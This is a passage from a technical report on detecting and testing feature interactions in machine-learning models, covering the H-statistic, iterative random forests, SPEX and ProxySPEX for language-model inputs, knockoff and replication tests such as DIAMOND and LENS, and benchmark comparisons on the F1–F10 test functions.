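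For the Miami house-price model in the documentation, the whole-model H² is 0.10, so interactions of all orders together account for about a tenth of the variation in the predicted log price. A second example uses two boosted-tree libraries, XGBoost and LightGBM, to classify iris flowers into three species. The whole-model H² for the three class probabilities is 0.03, 0.16 and 0.12 with XGBoost, but 0.30, 0.42 and 0.16 with LightGBM, although both models were trained on the same 120 flowers. A high value can therefore reflect the choice of algorithm as much as the data.

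### How quickly the candidates multiply

| Features | Pairs | Sets of three | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 |
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 | 27,405 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 3.9 million |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166 million | 41 billion |

Once the pairwise surfaces are available, each set of three features needs one more PD function, which takes n² predictions. With 500 rows and 100 features, computing this for every set of three would take about 40 billion predictions. The hstats documentation therefore suggests limiting the three-way stage to a number of features that grows with the cube root of p. For 100 features, that means about five features, which form ten sets of three.

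Estimates also become less precise as interactions involve more features. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) studied a common way of estimating Shapley interaction scores from m randomly sampled feature sets. They prove that the variance bound grows with pᵏ⁻¹/m for an interaction among k of p features. With 50 features, moving from pairs to sets of three takes 50 times as many samples to keep the same bound.

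In a tree ensemble, the depth of the trees limits which interactions need to be checked. Friedman and Popescu point out that capturing an interaction among a given number of features requires rules with at least that many conditions. If no path in the ensemble has more than three splits, the model has no four-way interactions on the scale where the trees' outputs are added.

### Reading interactions from decision paths

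Basu, Kumbier and colleagues (2017), in *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*, avoid listing the candidates. Their method reads the trees, so it does not treat the model as a black box:

1. It grows a random forest and measures the importance of each feature. It then grows another forest that considers important features more often at each split, and repeats this several times.
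2. For every row and tree, it lists the features on the row's path. It draws rows of one class at random and keeps only the features that their lists share. After five rounds, mostly features that often occur together remain.
3. It repeats the search on 10 to 30 bootstrap samples. An interaction's stability score is the share of samples in which it turns up.

In simulations with Boolean rules of up to eight features, the method's most stable result was often the complete rule. An ordinary forest rarely recovered interactions of more than two features. Basu and colleagues also applied the method to 7,809 DNA sequences from fruit-fly embryos, to predict which ones switch genes on. It found 20 stable pairs of gene-regulating proteins, and earlier work had reported 80% of them as physical interactions. It also found interactions of three proteins, including one between Krüppel, Giant and Zelda.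 Fewer than 10% of the sequences were active when Krüppel binding was below its median, compared with up to 60% when all three proteins bound strongly. In human cells, the method found a set of six features linked to RNA splicing, out of more than 10¹¹ possible sets of six.

Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not distinguish additive from non-additive effects. Two important features can share many paths even if the model simply adds their effects. The stable sets are therefore candidates for interactions as this report defines them, and confirming them still requires a three-way H or a plot like the one for Krüppel.

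Later theory shows how path counts can separate the two cases. *Provable Boolean Interaction Recovery from Tree Ensemble obtained via Random Forests* (2021) considers walks down a random tree, with an equal chance of going left or right at each split. A set of k conditions can appear in at most 1/2ᵏ of these walks. The paper proves that, with high probability, a set reaches this maximum only if it is a true Boolean interaction or a union of several.

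Suppose the outcome changes only when x₁ and x₂ are both low, and that half the trees split on x₁ first and half on x₂. The two conditions appear together in 1/4 of random walks down the trees, which is the maximum for two conditions, but "x₁ is low" appears in only 3/8, below its maximum of 1/2. If the features have separate additive effects instead, each condition reaches 1/2 alone and the two together still reach 1/4. *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (Vuk, Ihlo and Behr, 2025) keeps only the smallest sets that come close to the maximum for their size, which removes the additive pair. To explain a single prediction, it also requires the set to be common on the paths that the case follows. Its guarantees assume that the data come from a sum of threshold rules, so they do not cover smooth interactions.

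### Sparse recovery for language models

The inputs of a language model can run to hundreds of words, and an analyst can test their effect by masking some of them. Code each word as +1 if the model sees it and −1 if it is masked. The output is then a sum over all sets of words, where each set contributes a coefficient times the product of its words' codes. If every word is masked independently half the time, this is the functional decomposition, and the square of a set's coefficient is its interaction energy. A text of 100 words has 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, find the large ones without listing the sets, on the assumption that there are few of them and that each involves few words:

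1. SPEX runs the model on 256 masks with a special structure. A Fourier transform turns the 256 outputs into 256 sums, and every coefficient falls into exactly one of them. If few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient.
2. It repeats the 256 runs after flipping the same group of words in every mask, so that visible words become masked and masked words visible. A coefficient changes sign if its set shares an odd number of words with the flipped group. Over many such groups, the pattern of sign changes identifies the set. SPEX takes the groups from an error-correcting code, so it can identify the set even if smaller coefficients distort some of the signs.
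3. It does all this for three different mask structures. Once it has identified a coefficient, it subtracts it from the sums for all three. A sum that held two large coefficients may now hold one, which SPEX can identify in turn.

The number of model calls SPEX needs grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs. With these settings, it needs 21,504 calls for 12 to 36 inputs and 43,008 calls for 974 to 1,992 inputs.

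Kang and colleagues randomly masked features and measured faithfulness as R², the share of the resulting variation in the model's output that an explanation reproduces. The features were words in film reviews and sentences in HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia articles. A dash marks fits that required too much computation.

| Input | Main effects | Up to pairs | Up to three | Up to four | SPEX |
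|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | – | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | – | – | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | – | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | – | – | 0.63 |

SPEX is most useful for long inputs, where the only alternative is to fit main effects. For inputs of 16 to 31 sentences, fitting all sets of up to three features worked better than SPEX.

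Kang and colleagues also checked whether the strongest interactions in HotpotQA contained the sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than the other interaction methods. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the human annotations are a flat list of sentences, while SPEX reports combinations. The objection is sound because the test gives a single marked sentence as much credit as a combination of marked sentences, so the score cannot show whether the combinations are right.

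### Using trees as a stand-in

Making tens of thousands of calls to a large model takes a lot of computation. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many calls for the same faithfulness. Its authors noticed that when a set of features has a large interaction, its subsets usually have large effects too. Across 20 film reviews and captioned images, they took the sets with the largest coefficients and removed one feature at a time. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest.

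Boosted trees learn such structures easily, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the language model's output from the mask. It then calculates the coefficients exactly from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set. For an input of 256 words, Butler and colleagues used between 4,096 and 16,384 calls. The explanations were about 15% to 25% more faithful than main effects alone, on inputs ranging from 60 image patches and words to 512 words.

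The shortcut fails when the parts of an interaction have no effects of their own. A tree is built one split at a time, and for x₁x₂x₃ no first split improves the prediction. Butler and colleagues report that the boosted trees did poorly on a simulated function made up only of five-way interactions. ProxySPEX is therefore weakest on the same interactions that pairwise H misses.

Thies and colleagues address this with ProxySHAP, which also estimates the interactions in the difference between the trees and the model and adds them as a correction. The correction removes bias but introduces the sampling variance described above. They recommend the correction for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of sampled sets is far above pᵏ⁻¹. Without it, ProxySHAP can handle more than 1,000 features. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX. In many of the tabular tests the explained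 model was itself a boosted tree ensemble, which favours a tree-based stand-in, but the advantage also held for neural networks.

These methods are useful for tabular data as well as text. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses SPEX to choose which interactions to add to an additive model, with only 100 to 500 queries.

### Displaying many features at once

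A surface plot can show how the prediction varies with only two features. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) handles more by showing only the interactions that matter for one case. It plots the average prediction against one feature, then adds the other features one by one. At each step it draws a new curve from the rows that resemble the case on the added features. For bike rentals on a winter weekend, the curve for all rows peaks at the rush hours. Restricting the rows to weekends replaces those peaks with one in the afternoon, and restricting them further to winter lowers the curve, especially in the morning.

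For each curve, FINCH uses the 5% of rows most similar to the case, with a minimum of 50, plus any that are almost identical to it. As the analyst adds features, the number of rows stops falling and the rows become less similar to the case instead. FINCH shows the distribution of these rows so that users can judge how similar they are.

FINCH uses only real rows, which avoids predictions for impossible combinations but mixes up the effects of correlated features. For example, suppose the model is f = x₁ + x₂, and both features are normal with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Across all rows, the curve for x₁ has a slope of 1.9, because x₂ rises with x₁. Among rows with similar values of x₂, the slope is close to 1. The curves are not parallel, so FINCH would show an interaction even though the model is additive.

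In a study with five machine-learning experts, FINCH scored 82 out of 100 for usability. All five struggled with the view that separates a feature's main effect from its interactions, and only three felt they understood it in the end.

### Do second-order terms usually suffice?

For tabular data, most of the evidence suggests that pairwise interactions are enough. In the Miami model, all interactions together make up only a tenth of the variation, so those among three or more features cannot matter much on average. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) trained additive models with interaction terms on bike-sharing data. Accuracy was 0.916 with terms of up to two features, 0.918 with three and 0.930 with four, a small gain that did not level off at three. The average time to compute a provably correct explanation rose from 243 seconds with terms of up to two features to 914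 seconds with three, and with four only 32% of cases finished within an hour.

Results for language models are more mixed. Pairs are nearly enough for short film reviews, where they bring R² to 0.96. For HotpotQA questions with 8 to 15 sentences, pairs bring R² to only 0.63, and sets of three and four add another 0.21. Higher-order interactions are expected here because the questions require the model to combine facts from several sentences. Too little data cannot explain the shortfall, since 15 sentences have only 105 pairs and Kang and colleagues used thousands of masks. However, these scores are for texts with about half their sentences masked, which are unlike the texts the model normally receives.

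An analyst can use Zhu and Apley's R² to check a particular model for higher-order interactions. Even if R² is close to 1, these interactions can matter for a few cases. If R² is well below 1, features whose total H exceeds what their pairwise interactions explain are the best place to start looking for three-way interactions.

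## When is a measured interaction more than fitting noise?

Interaction energy is a mean of squares, so random errors in a fitted model add to it instead of cancelling. Gao and Sun split a pair's expected energy into the energy of the average interaction that the algorithm would learn over many training samples and the variance of the learned interaction from sample to sample. This variance is above zero for any flexible model trained on limited data, so nearly every pair gets a positive score.

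Some spurious interactions come from the algorithm and not from chance. Suppose the outcome is 2x₁ + x₂, where both features are −1 or +1 with equal probability. A tree with three leaves splits on x₁ first and then has one split left, which it uses on x₂ where x₁ is +1. Its predictions are −2 when x₁ is −1, and 1 or 3 otherwise, which equals

2x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂

The outcome is additive, but the tree has an H² of 1/18 (H = 0.24). A tree that makes the same splits on every sample has this interaction every time.

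No fixed cutoff for H can separate real interactions from fitted noise, because the value of H when two features don't interact depends on the algorithm, the number of rows, the noise and the two features' main effects. A test therefore has to estimate from the data the value of H expected by chance.

### Friedman and Popescu's bootstrap

The null hypothesis of Friedman and Popescu's test is that the function behind the data has no interactions. The test needs the training data and the training procedure:

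1. Fit an additive model, for example an ensemble of trees with one split each.
2. Give every row an artificial outcome, which is its additive prediction plus the residual of a randomly chosen row. For a classifier, draw the class from the additive model's probabilities.
3. Train the full model on the artificial data in the same way as the original, and compute H.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and compare the original H with the resulting values.

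The artificial data keep the real feature values, so if correlations between features lead the algorithm to learn spurious interactions, the same correlations should raise the comparison values too.

One weakness is that the artificial data, which contain no interactions, can be noisier than the real data. If the real data contain interactions, the additive model misses them and they end up in the residuals, where shuffling turns them into noise. The extra noise should raise the comparison values and make weak interactions harder to detect.

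### The limit on refitting

The usual p-value for such a test is (k + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of refits and k is the number of refits with an H at least as high as the original. It can never be below 1/(B + 1). Friedman and Popescu used ten refits, so their smallest possible p-value was 0.09. They instead compared each H with the standard deviation of the ten values.

Testing many pairs makes the limit much more restrictive. Analysts usually try to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected false discovery proportion (FDP), the share of reported pairs that do not interact. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction does this even when the p-values depend on each other. At the 5% level, keeping k of P pairs requires the k-th smallest p-value to be at most

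0.05k / (P × L), where L = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/P

With 50 features there are 1,225 pairs and L is 7.69, so keeping three pairs requires p-values of at most 0.000016. Reaching p-values that small takes about 63,000 refits. Gao and Sun estimate that the refits, at seven seconds each, would take five days on one graphics processor.

With 100 refits, no pair out of 1,225 can pass the test, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099 and even the loosest threshold, which applies when all the pairs are kept, is 0.0065. Gao and Sun ran the test with 100 refits on 440 synthetic datasets, and it never kept a pair. An analyst can get smaller p-values by fitting a normal curve to the 100 values, but this assumes that the curve is accurate far out in its tail.

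### The interaction difference test

The test in *Interaction Difference Hypothesis Test for Prediction Models* (Welchowski and Edelmann, 2024) requires no refitting. Its null hypothesis is that no feature in a chosen set interacts with any other feature. Under this hypothesis, the model is the sum of the single-feature PD functions for the set and the joint PD function of all the remaining features. When the set contains only one feature, the total H-statistic measures departure from this same equality.

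The test compares the variance of the predictions with the variance of this sum. For x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with independent features of −1 or +1, the variances are 3 and 2, and the difference of 1 is the interaction energy. To get a standard error, Welchowski and Edelmann use the identity

Var(A) − Var(B) = Cov(A + B, A − B)

Each held-out row contributes one product to the covariance, and an ordinary Z-test checks whether the products average to zero. The test needs only a trained model, held-out rows, and the data used to compute the model's partial dependence functions.

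The test's weak point is that the fitted model usually has spurious interactions. The theory assumes that these shrink fast enough, which Welchowski and Edelmann expect if the training set grows faster than the test set. If they don't, a large enough test set makes them significant. For example, if spurious interactions make up 1% of the variance of the predictions, a rough calculation puts Z at about 0.05√n for n test rows. That is 1.6 for 1,000 rows, which is not significant, but 5 for 10,000 rows, which is.

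The simulations only partly address this problem. In linear models, the false positive rate stayed at about 5%, but the fitted models left out the tested interactions, so they could not have learned spurious ones. With random forests on simulated credit data, the rate was also close to 5% when the features were independent, but it rose slightly with sample size for sets of two or three dependent features. Several hundred rows were enough to detect the planted interactions about 80% of the time.

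A second version of the test uses the outcomes. Its null hypothesis is that the model's interactions do not reduce squared error on held-out data. This version guards better against fitted noise, because interactions learned from noise should increase that error. On Friedman's benchmark, its false positive rate was slightly below 5%, and it detected the interaction more than 80% of the time with only 100 rows.

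Welchowski and Edelmann also applied both versions to an XGBoost model of the Boston housing data. With the first version, they found interactions for six features. Removing them all would have raised the squared error significantly, and four features also passed the second version on their own: air pollution, highway access, the property tax rate and the pupil–teacher ratio. Friedman and Popescu listed five features for the same data, but only pollution and the pupil–teacher ratio are among these four. Some of the difference may arise because the two studies tested different models.

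### Leaving features out

Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, measure how much an interaction contributes to accuracy. They train the model with all features, without feature j, without feature k and without both. If Δ is the increase in prediction error after leaving features out, the score is

Δⱼ + Δₖ − Δⱼₖ

For x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with squared error, leaving out either variable also removes the product, so Δ₁ and Δ₂ are both 2. Δ₁₂ is 3, so the score is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, which is the interaction energy. Little and colleagues reject the null hypothesis that the score is zero if a confidence interval computed from the rows' individual scores excludes zero.

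The first version, iLOCO-Split, trains on half the data and computes the scores on the other half. Scoring one pair takes four model fits, and scoring all pairs of 50 features takes at least 1,276. The second version, iLOCO-MP, trains 10,000 small models, each on a random 20% of the rows and 20% of the features. To leave out a feature, it averages only the models trained without that feature. This needs no further training, but it works only for ensembles built this way.

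Both versions of the score mix interaction with other effects. If two important features are strongly correlated, leaving out one does little harm because the other replaces it, but leaving out both does a lot, so the score is strongly negative. Little and colleagues use these negative scores to find important correlated features, but the same effect can hide a real interaction between them. With squared error, the score also includes any three-way interaction that involves both features.

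In the simulations published with iLOCO, which used 500 rows and ten features, both versions of the method ranked a planted interaction first more often than H, Faith-Shap and iterative random forests did. Given enough rows, the 90% intervals for a pair without an interaction contained the intended value at least 90% of the time. However, that value is the score of the trained models, which may not be zero even when the pair does not interact. The theory for iLOCO-MP requires each small model's share of the rows to shrink as the data grow, but the experiments kept it at 20%.

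A significant interaction score still needs checking. In an example with car ratings, one of the highest-scoring pairs was "4 doors" with "5+ doors". These columns are two categories of the same feature, so no car can belong to both.

### Knockoffs

*Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents DIAMOND, a method that adds a synthetic copy of each feature, called a knockoff, to the data. Knockoffs have the same correlations as the original features but carry no further information about the outcome. Any detected interaction that involves a knockoff must therefore be false, and the number of these indicates how many of the other detected interactions are false. The null hypothesis for each pair is that it adds no information about the outcome once the real interactions are known.

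DIAMOND trains one model on the original features and the knockoffs together and scores every pair with an existing measure, such as SHAP interaction values for trees. These scores tend to be high when both features are important, even if they do not interact. DIAMOND therefore predicts each pair's score from the importance of its two features and keeps only the part it cannot predict.

DIAMOND then chooses a cutoff. Suppose 20 pairs of original features score above it, along with five pairs that mix an original feature with a knockoff and one pair of two knockoffs. The estimated false discovery rate is (5 − 1)/20 = 20%. The subtraction corrects for there being twice as many mixed pairs as original pairs. DIAMOND picks the lowest cutoff that keeps the estimate within the chosen limit, usually 20%.

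The method assumes that the knockoffs reproduce the joint distribution of the features and that false pairs of original features score like pairs that include knockoffs. It needs derivatives or tree structures to compute its scores, so it is not a black-box method. It also cannot distinguish a direct interaction from one that arises because both features interact with a third.

Chen and colleagues tested DIAMOND on ten functions, F1 to F10, with 20,000 rows and 30 features, ten of them relevant. The false discovery rate stayed below the 20% limit with every type of model. It also stayed below the limit when they shuffled each column separately to make knockoffs that were meant to be invalid. However, a shuffled column is a valid knockoff if the features are independent, as in random draws like these, so this result provides little evidence about poor knockoffs for correlated features.

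### Replication in a second model

To study proxy pairs, Gao and Sun compared two models trained on separate parts of the data. Their method, LENS, reserves a third part for the test. For each pair, it computes the table of remainders that is left after removing the main effects, once for each model. It then calculates how much of the first table the second reproduces:

θ = (mean product of matching cells) / (mean square of the first table)

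In the house-price example, the first model's remainders are +25, −25, −25 and +25, in thousands. If a second model's remainders are +20, −20, −20 and +20, then θ is 500/625 = 0.8. If the second model's remainders have the opposite signs, θ is negative. Independent errors in the two models average out in the products, but would add up in a square.

Systematic errors do not average out. If both models learn the same faint artefact, as the three-leaf tree could, θ is close to 1 however small the artefact is. LENS therefore also sets a minimum size. The reproduced strength is θ times the root-mean-square size of the first table, or 20 in the example. The null hypothesis is that this strength is no greater than the largest of three values:

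- a quarter of the pair's strength in the first model
- a quarter of the typical strength over all pairs
- 2% of the standard deviation of the predictions

For the four houses, with only one pair, these are 6.25, 6.25 and 1.9. The pair's measured interaction therefore has to be significantly above 6.25. The standard error comes from the rows in the third part of the data, and the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction accounts for testing all pairs.

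LENS needs two model fits regardless of the number of features, and testing 1,225 pairs took about four minutes. But each model learns from only a third of the data, so weak interactions may not replicate. Like other methods based on PD surfaces, LENS also misses interactions that cancel out when averaged, and it can report proxy pairs that both models have learned.

The tests differ in what an analyst has to supply:

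| Test | Models to train for 50 features | Other requirements | Can test a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap of H | about 63,000 to keep three pairs | additive model | yes, with its training data and procedure |
| Interaction difference | none | held-out data | yes |
| iLOCO-Split | at least 1,276 | held-out data | no |
| iLOCO-MP | 10,000 small models | none | no |
| DIAMOND | 1 | knockoffs, access to the model's internals | no |
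| LENS | 2 | third part of the data | no |

### Tests on data with known interactions

Gao and Sun compared LENS with four of these methods, leaving out the interaction difference test. For H, they used 100 refits and a normal curve. They also included FAST, which ranks pairs and keeps the number of top pairs that minimizes the validation error of an additive model with pair terms.

The additive design has 50 features, three curved or straight main effects and no interactions, so every pair a method reports is a false positive. The sparse design adds three interactions, 1.5x₀x₁ + x₂x₃ + 0.75x₄x₅. F1 to F10 are the functions Chen and colleagues used. Each design has 20,000 rows, and the results are averages over 20 runs. Power is the share of real interacting pairs a method finds.

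| Method | Model | Additive: runs with a false pair | Sparse: FDP | Sparse: power | F1–F10: FDP | F1–F10: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | XGBoost | 10% | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| LENS | neural network | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| DIAMOND | XGBoost | 90% | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND | neural network | 65% | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Bootstrap of H² | XGBoost | 100% | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
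| iLOCO-Split | XGBoost | 45% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| iLOCO-MP | trees | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| FAST | additive trees | 30% | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

On the sparse design, most methods found all three interactions but also reported many false ones. The bootstrap reported 74 pairs on average, iLOCO-Split 399 and iLOCO-MP 488. LENS with XGBoost reported exactly the three real pairs in 19 of 20 runs.

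In 83% of the pairs that the bootstrap falsely identified as interacting, both features were irrelevant, so the denominator of H² was close to zero. H² then varies greatly between fits, and a normal distribution fits it poorly.

For iLOCO-Split, 67% of the false pairs also consisted of two irrelevant features. Four separately trained models never make exactly the same errors, and with thousands of test rows, tiny differences between them become significant. This is consistent with the accurate intervals that Little and colleagues report, because those intervals describe the trained models, including their differences. In iLOCO-MP, leaving out a feature changes how often the others appear in the remaining small models. This shifts the predictions even for an additive function, and using 100,000 small models did not help.

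DIAMOND's false pairs were of a different kind, and on the additive design with XGBoost, 96% of them joined two features that both had main effects. The fitted model represents a little of the curved main effects as an interaction, which knockoffs cannot reproduce because they have no effect on the outcome. LENS's few false pairs in that setting were of the same kind. On the sparse design, 83% of FAST's false pairs included one feature with a main effect, because the pair term helped to fit the rest of that feature's curve.

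DIAMOND's results on F1 to F10 agree with its paper, with a false discovery proportion well below 20%. But all ten functions contain interactions, so that benchmark could not show how DIAMOND behaves when there are none. On the additive design, which has no interactions, DIAMOND with XGBoost reported false pairs in 90% of runs, so its false discovery rate was 90%, far above the 20% limit. Lowering the limit to 5% made no difference on this design.

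Gao and Sun developed LENS and also chose the additive and sparse designs, so the comparison may favour their method. They gave every method far more data than Little and colleagues used. But iLOCO-Split had an FDP of 0.76 on the sparse design even with only 45 pairs, so a large number of pairs does not fully explain its errors.

Both the second model and the comparison of patterns matter. When Gao and Sun kept every pair whose strength in the first XGBoost model exceeded the minimum, the false discovery proportion on the sparse design rose from 0.01 to 0.51. When they required the strength to exceed the minimum in both models but didn't compare the patterns, it was still 0.49. Two models fitted to noise can have equally strong interactions for the same pair, but the patterns differ.

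### What the minimum size gives up

LENS's power on F1 to F10 looks low because the benchmark counts every pair of features that appears together in a term of the formula. Of the 104 such pairs, 40 have an interaction below 2% of the function's standard deviation, including two with none. LENS found 91% of the other 64 pairs with XGBoost and all of them with the neural network. DIAMOND found 45% to 47%.

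A lower minimum would let in more false pairs, and a higher one would lose more real ones. For XGBoost, Gao and Sun report:

| Minimum size, as a share of the predictions' standard deviation | Runs without real interactions that report a pair | Share of the 64 stronger pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| none | 93% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 49% | 100% |
| 1% | 33% | 100% |
| 2% (default) | 6% | 91% |
| 3% | 0% | 82% |
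| 5% | 0% | 64% |

Without the 2% minimum, the neural network did even worse, with an average of 403 of the 1,225 pairs reported on the additive design. Gao and Sun chose 2% using separate pilot runs of their synthetic data, so another dataset may need a different value.

Changing the significance level from 1% to 20% did not alter any list on the synthetic data, because thousands of test rows make the standard errors tiny. With that much data, the minimum size determines which pairs LENS reports, so analysts should set it to the smallest effect that matters in their application, in the units of the prediction.

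## How well do the measures recover known interactions?

Nobody knows for certain which features interact in a real dataset, so researchers test interaction measures on functions they write themselves. They generate data from a function, fit a model, score every pair of features, and check whether the pairs that share a term in the function get the highest scores.

### Scoring a ranking

Recall in the top 15 is the share of the true pairs that a measure ranks among its first 15. Average precision also takes the order into account. It is calculated by finding the share of pairs that are true down to the rank of each true pair, then averaging those shares. Suppose a function has three true pairs and a measure ranks them first, second and sixth. Recall is 1 because all three are in the top 15. The shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/6, so average precision is 0.83. It is below 1 because three false pairs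 rank above the last true one.

A function with 30 features has 435 pairs, so a random order would have a recall of only about 0.03.

Some studies report the AUC instead, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true pair outranks a randomly chosen false one. For a given AUC, the number of false pairs that outrank an average true pair grows with the total number of false pairs. At an AUC of 0.92, it is about three if there are 36 false pairs and about 34 if there are 425, which pushes the true pair out of the top 15.

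### Neural interaction detection and the F1–F10 functions

The most common test functions, F1 to F10, come from work on neural networks. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) used them in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* to test neural interaction detection (NID), which finds interactions from a network's weights. Features can interact in a network only if they feed into a common hidden unit. To score a pair of features, NID takes the smaller of their absolute weights at each unit in the first hidden layer and multiplies it by the unit's influence on the output, which it estimates from the absolute weights of the later layers. It then adds up these products over all the units.

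For example, suppose a unit has weights of 2, 1.5 and 0.1 for x₁, x₂ and x₃, and an influence of 0.5. The unit adds 0.75 to the score for x₁ and x₂ but only 0.05 to the score for x₁ and x₃. NID is fast because it makes no predictions, but it is not a black-box method. It can also report interactions that do not exist. In a network with one hidden layer, a unit that is active on all the data only adds up its inputs, but it still raises their interaction score.

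Each of the ten functions uses ten features and mixes pairwise and higher-order interactions. F5, for example, is

1/(1 + x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) + √exp(x₄ + x₅) + |x₆ + x₇| + x₈x₉x₁₀

Tsang and colleagues split terms with three or more features into pairs, so F5 has eight true pairs: three from the first term, one from each of the next two and three from the last.

NID had an average AUC of 0.92 over the ten functions. Additive Groves, which compares tree ensembles with and without an interaction, averaged 0.87, and the H-statistic averaged 0.76, though it beat Additive Groves on F5 and F6. The H-statistic was computed from a RuleFit model and NID from a neural network, so comparing their scores does not show whether the measure or the model caused the difference.

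A variant of NID's network gives each feature a small network to model its main effect. This raised the AUC on F4 from 0.85 to 0.996, because the ordinary network had represented main effects as spurious interactions. On F6, it lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.70. F6 contains the term √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), which a sum of three parabolas, one per feature, approximates well, so the variant learned main effects instead of the interaction.

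### The comparison by Gao and Sun

Gao and Sun compared rankings on F1 to F10, Friedman's benchmark and one other smooth function. They generated 10,000 rows for each function and repeated every test with 32 random seeds. The measures in the first two groups of the table scored the same fitted models. The third group contains published implementations of other methods.

| Measure | Model | Recall in the top 15 | Average precision |
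|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction energy | XGBoost | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Tree SHAP | XGBoost | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| H² | XGBoost | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Interaction energy | neural network | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Hessians | neural network | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| NID | neural network | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| TreeSHAP-IQ | own implementation | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Archipelago | own implementation | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| SHAP-IQ | own implementation | 0.72 | 0.71 |
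| Faith-Shap | own implementation | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| hstats | own implementation | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Iterative random forests | own implementation | 0.44 | 0.22 |

Interaction energy is the numerator of H², so the gap between 0.88 and 0.48 comes entirely from dividing by the joint effect. The hstats package gave almost the same result as Gao and Sun's own calculation of H², so a programming error is unlikely to explain the gap.

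LENS, which also ranks by energy, is Gao and Sun's own method, so they had an interest in its doing well. However, it leads Tree SHAP and Integrated Hessians by only 0.01. An analyst who can only query a model therefore loses no ranking accuracy compared with one who can read its trees or derivatives.

The low scores in the third group are harder to interpret. With 30 features there are about a billion feature sets, so SHAP-IQ and Faith-Shap have to sample them, and part of their error may be sampling noise. Iterative random forests do not separate additive from non-additive effects.

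NID's recall of 0.67 is consistent with its earlier AUC of 0.92. Tsang and colleagues ranked only 45 pairs per function, which left far fewer false pairs that could rank above the true ones. They also trained their networks with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero, and NID may do worse on a network trained without it.

### Do other studies agree?

Oh's simulations give an independent check on H. They cover seven functions with interactions, each with eight features and so 28 feature pairs. The score is precision among the k top-ranked pairs, where k is the number of pairs that actually interact.

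| Model | H² | Average absolute Shapley interaction |
|---|---|---|
| True function | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| XGBoost | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Neural network | 0.15 | 1.00 |

A random order would score between 0.04 and 0.11, depending on the function, so H² was not much better than chance on the neural network. Shapley scores from the same network ranked the interactions first every time, so the network had learned them. H² also worked perfectly on the true function, which has no small fitting errors that the denominator could magnify.

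The studies disagree most about random forests. H² was perfect on Oh's forests, but Inglis and colleagues found that H produced many strong false interactions on a forest fitted to Friedman's benchmark. Good performance on one forest therefore doesn't guarantee good performance on another.

### What the labels count as true

The labels come from the formula regardless of the interaction's size, so 40 of the 104 labelled pairs in F1 to F10 fall below Gao and Sun's 2% minimum. Of these 40, 38 come from splitting a higher-order term into pairs.

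The weak pairs are concentrated in a few functions. Only 3 of the 14 labelled pairs in F7 reach 2%, 4 of 15 in F9 and 2 of 8 in F6. Most of F7's weak pairs come from the term

1/(1 + (x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈)²)

When each feature lies between 0 and 1, the product of five features is usually tiny, with a mean of 1/32. The whole term has a standard deviation below 0.02, compared with more than 1 for F7. Yet it contains ten of the 14 pairs that a measure is supposed to find.

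The two pairs do not interact because the range of the features changed. Tsang and colleagues drew most features from −1 to 1, but Chen and colleagues drew them from 0 to 1 and kept the labels, and Gao and Sun used their version. On the new range, x₆ + x₇ is never negative, so the term |x₆ + x₇| in F5 equals x₆ + x₇, which is additive. Similarly, in F7, max(x₃x₄ + x₆, 0) becomes x₃x₄ + x₆, so x₃ and x₆ do not interact.

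The new range also makes some interactions easier to find. When the features range from −1 to 1, the term x₈x₉x₁₀ averages to zero in every pair's PD surface, but when they range from 0 to 1, the surface for x₈ and x₉ contains x₈x₉/2. H may therefore have scored low in the 2017 comparison partly because no measure based on PD surfaces could detect some of the labelled interactions.

All the measures are scored against the same labels, so comparing them is still informative. The absolute values are less informative because many of the labelled pairs barely interact. A recall of 0.88, for example, does not mean that energy misses 12% of the interactions that matter. On the other hand, the test is easy in two respects, because the features in F1 to F10 are independent and Gao and Sun added no noise to the outcomes.

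### Errors in the model and errors in the measure
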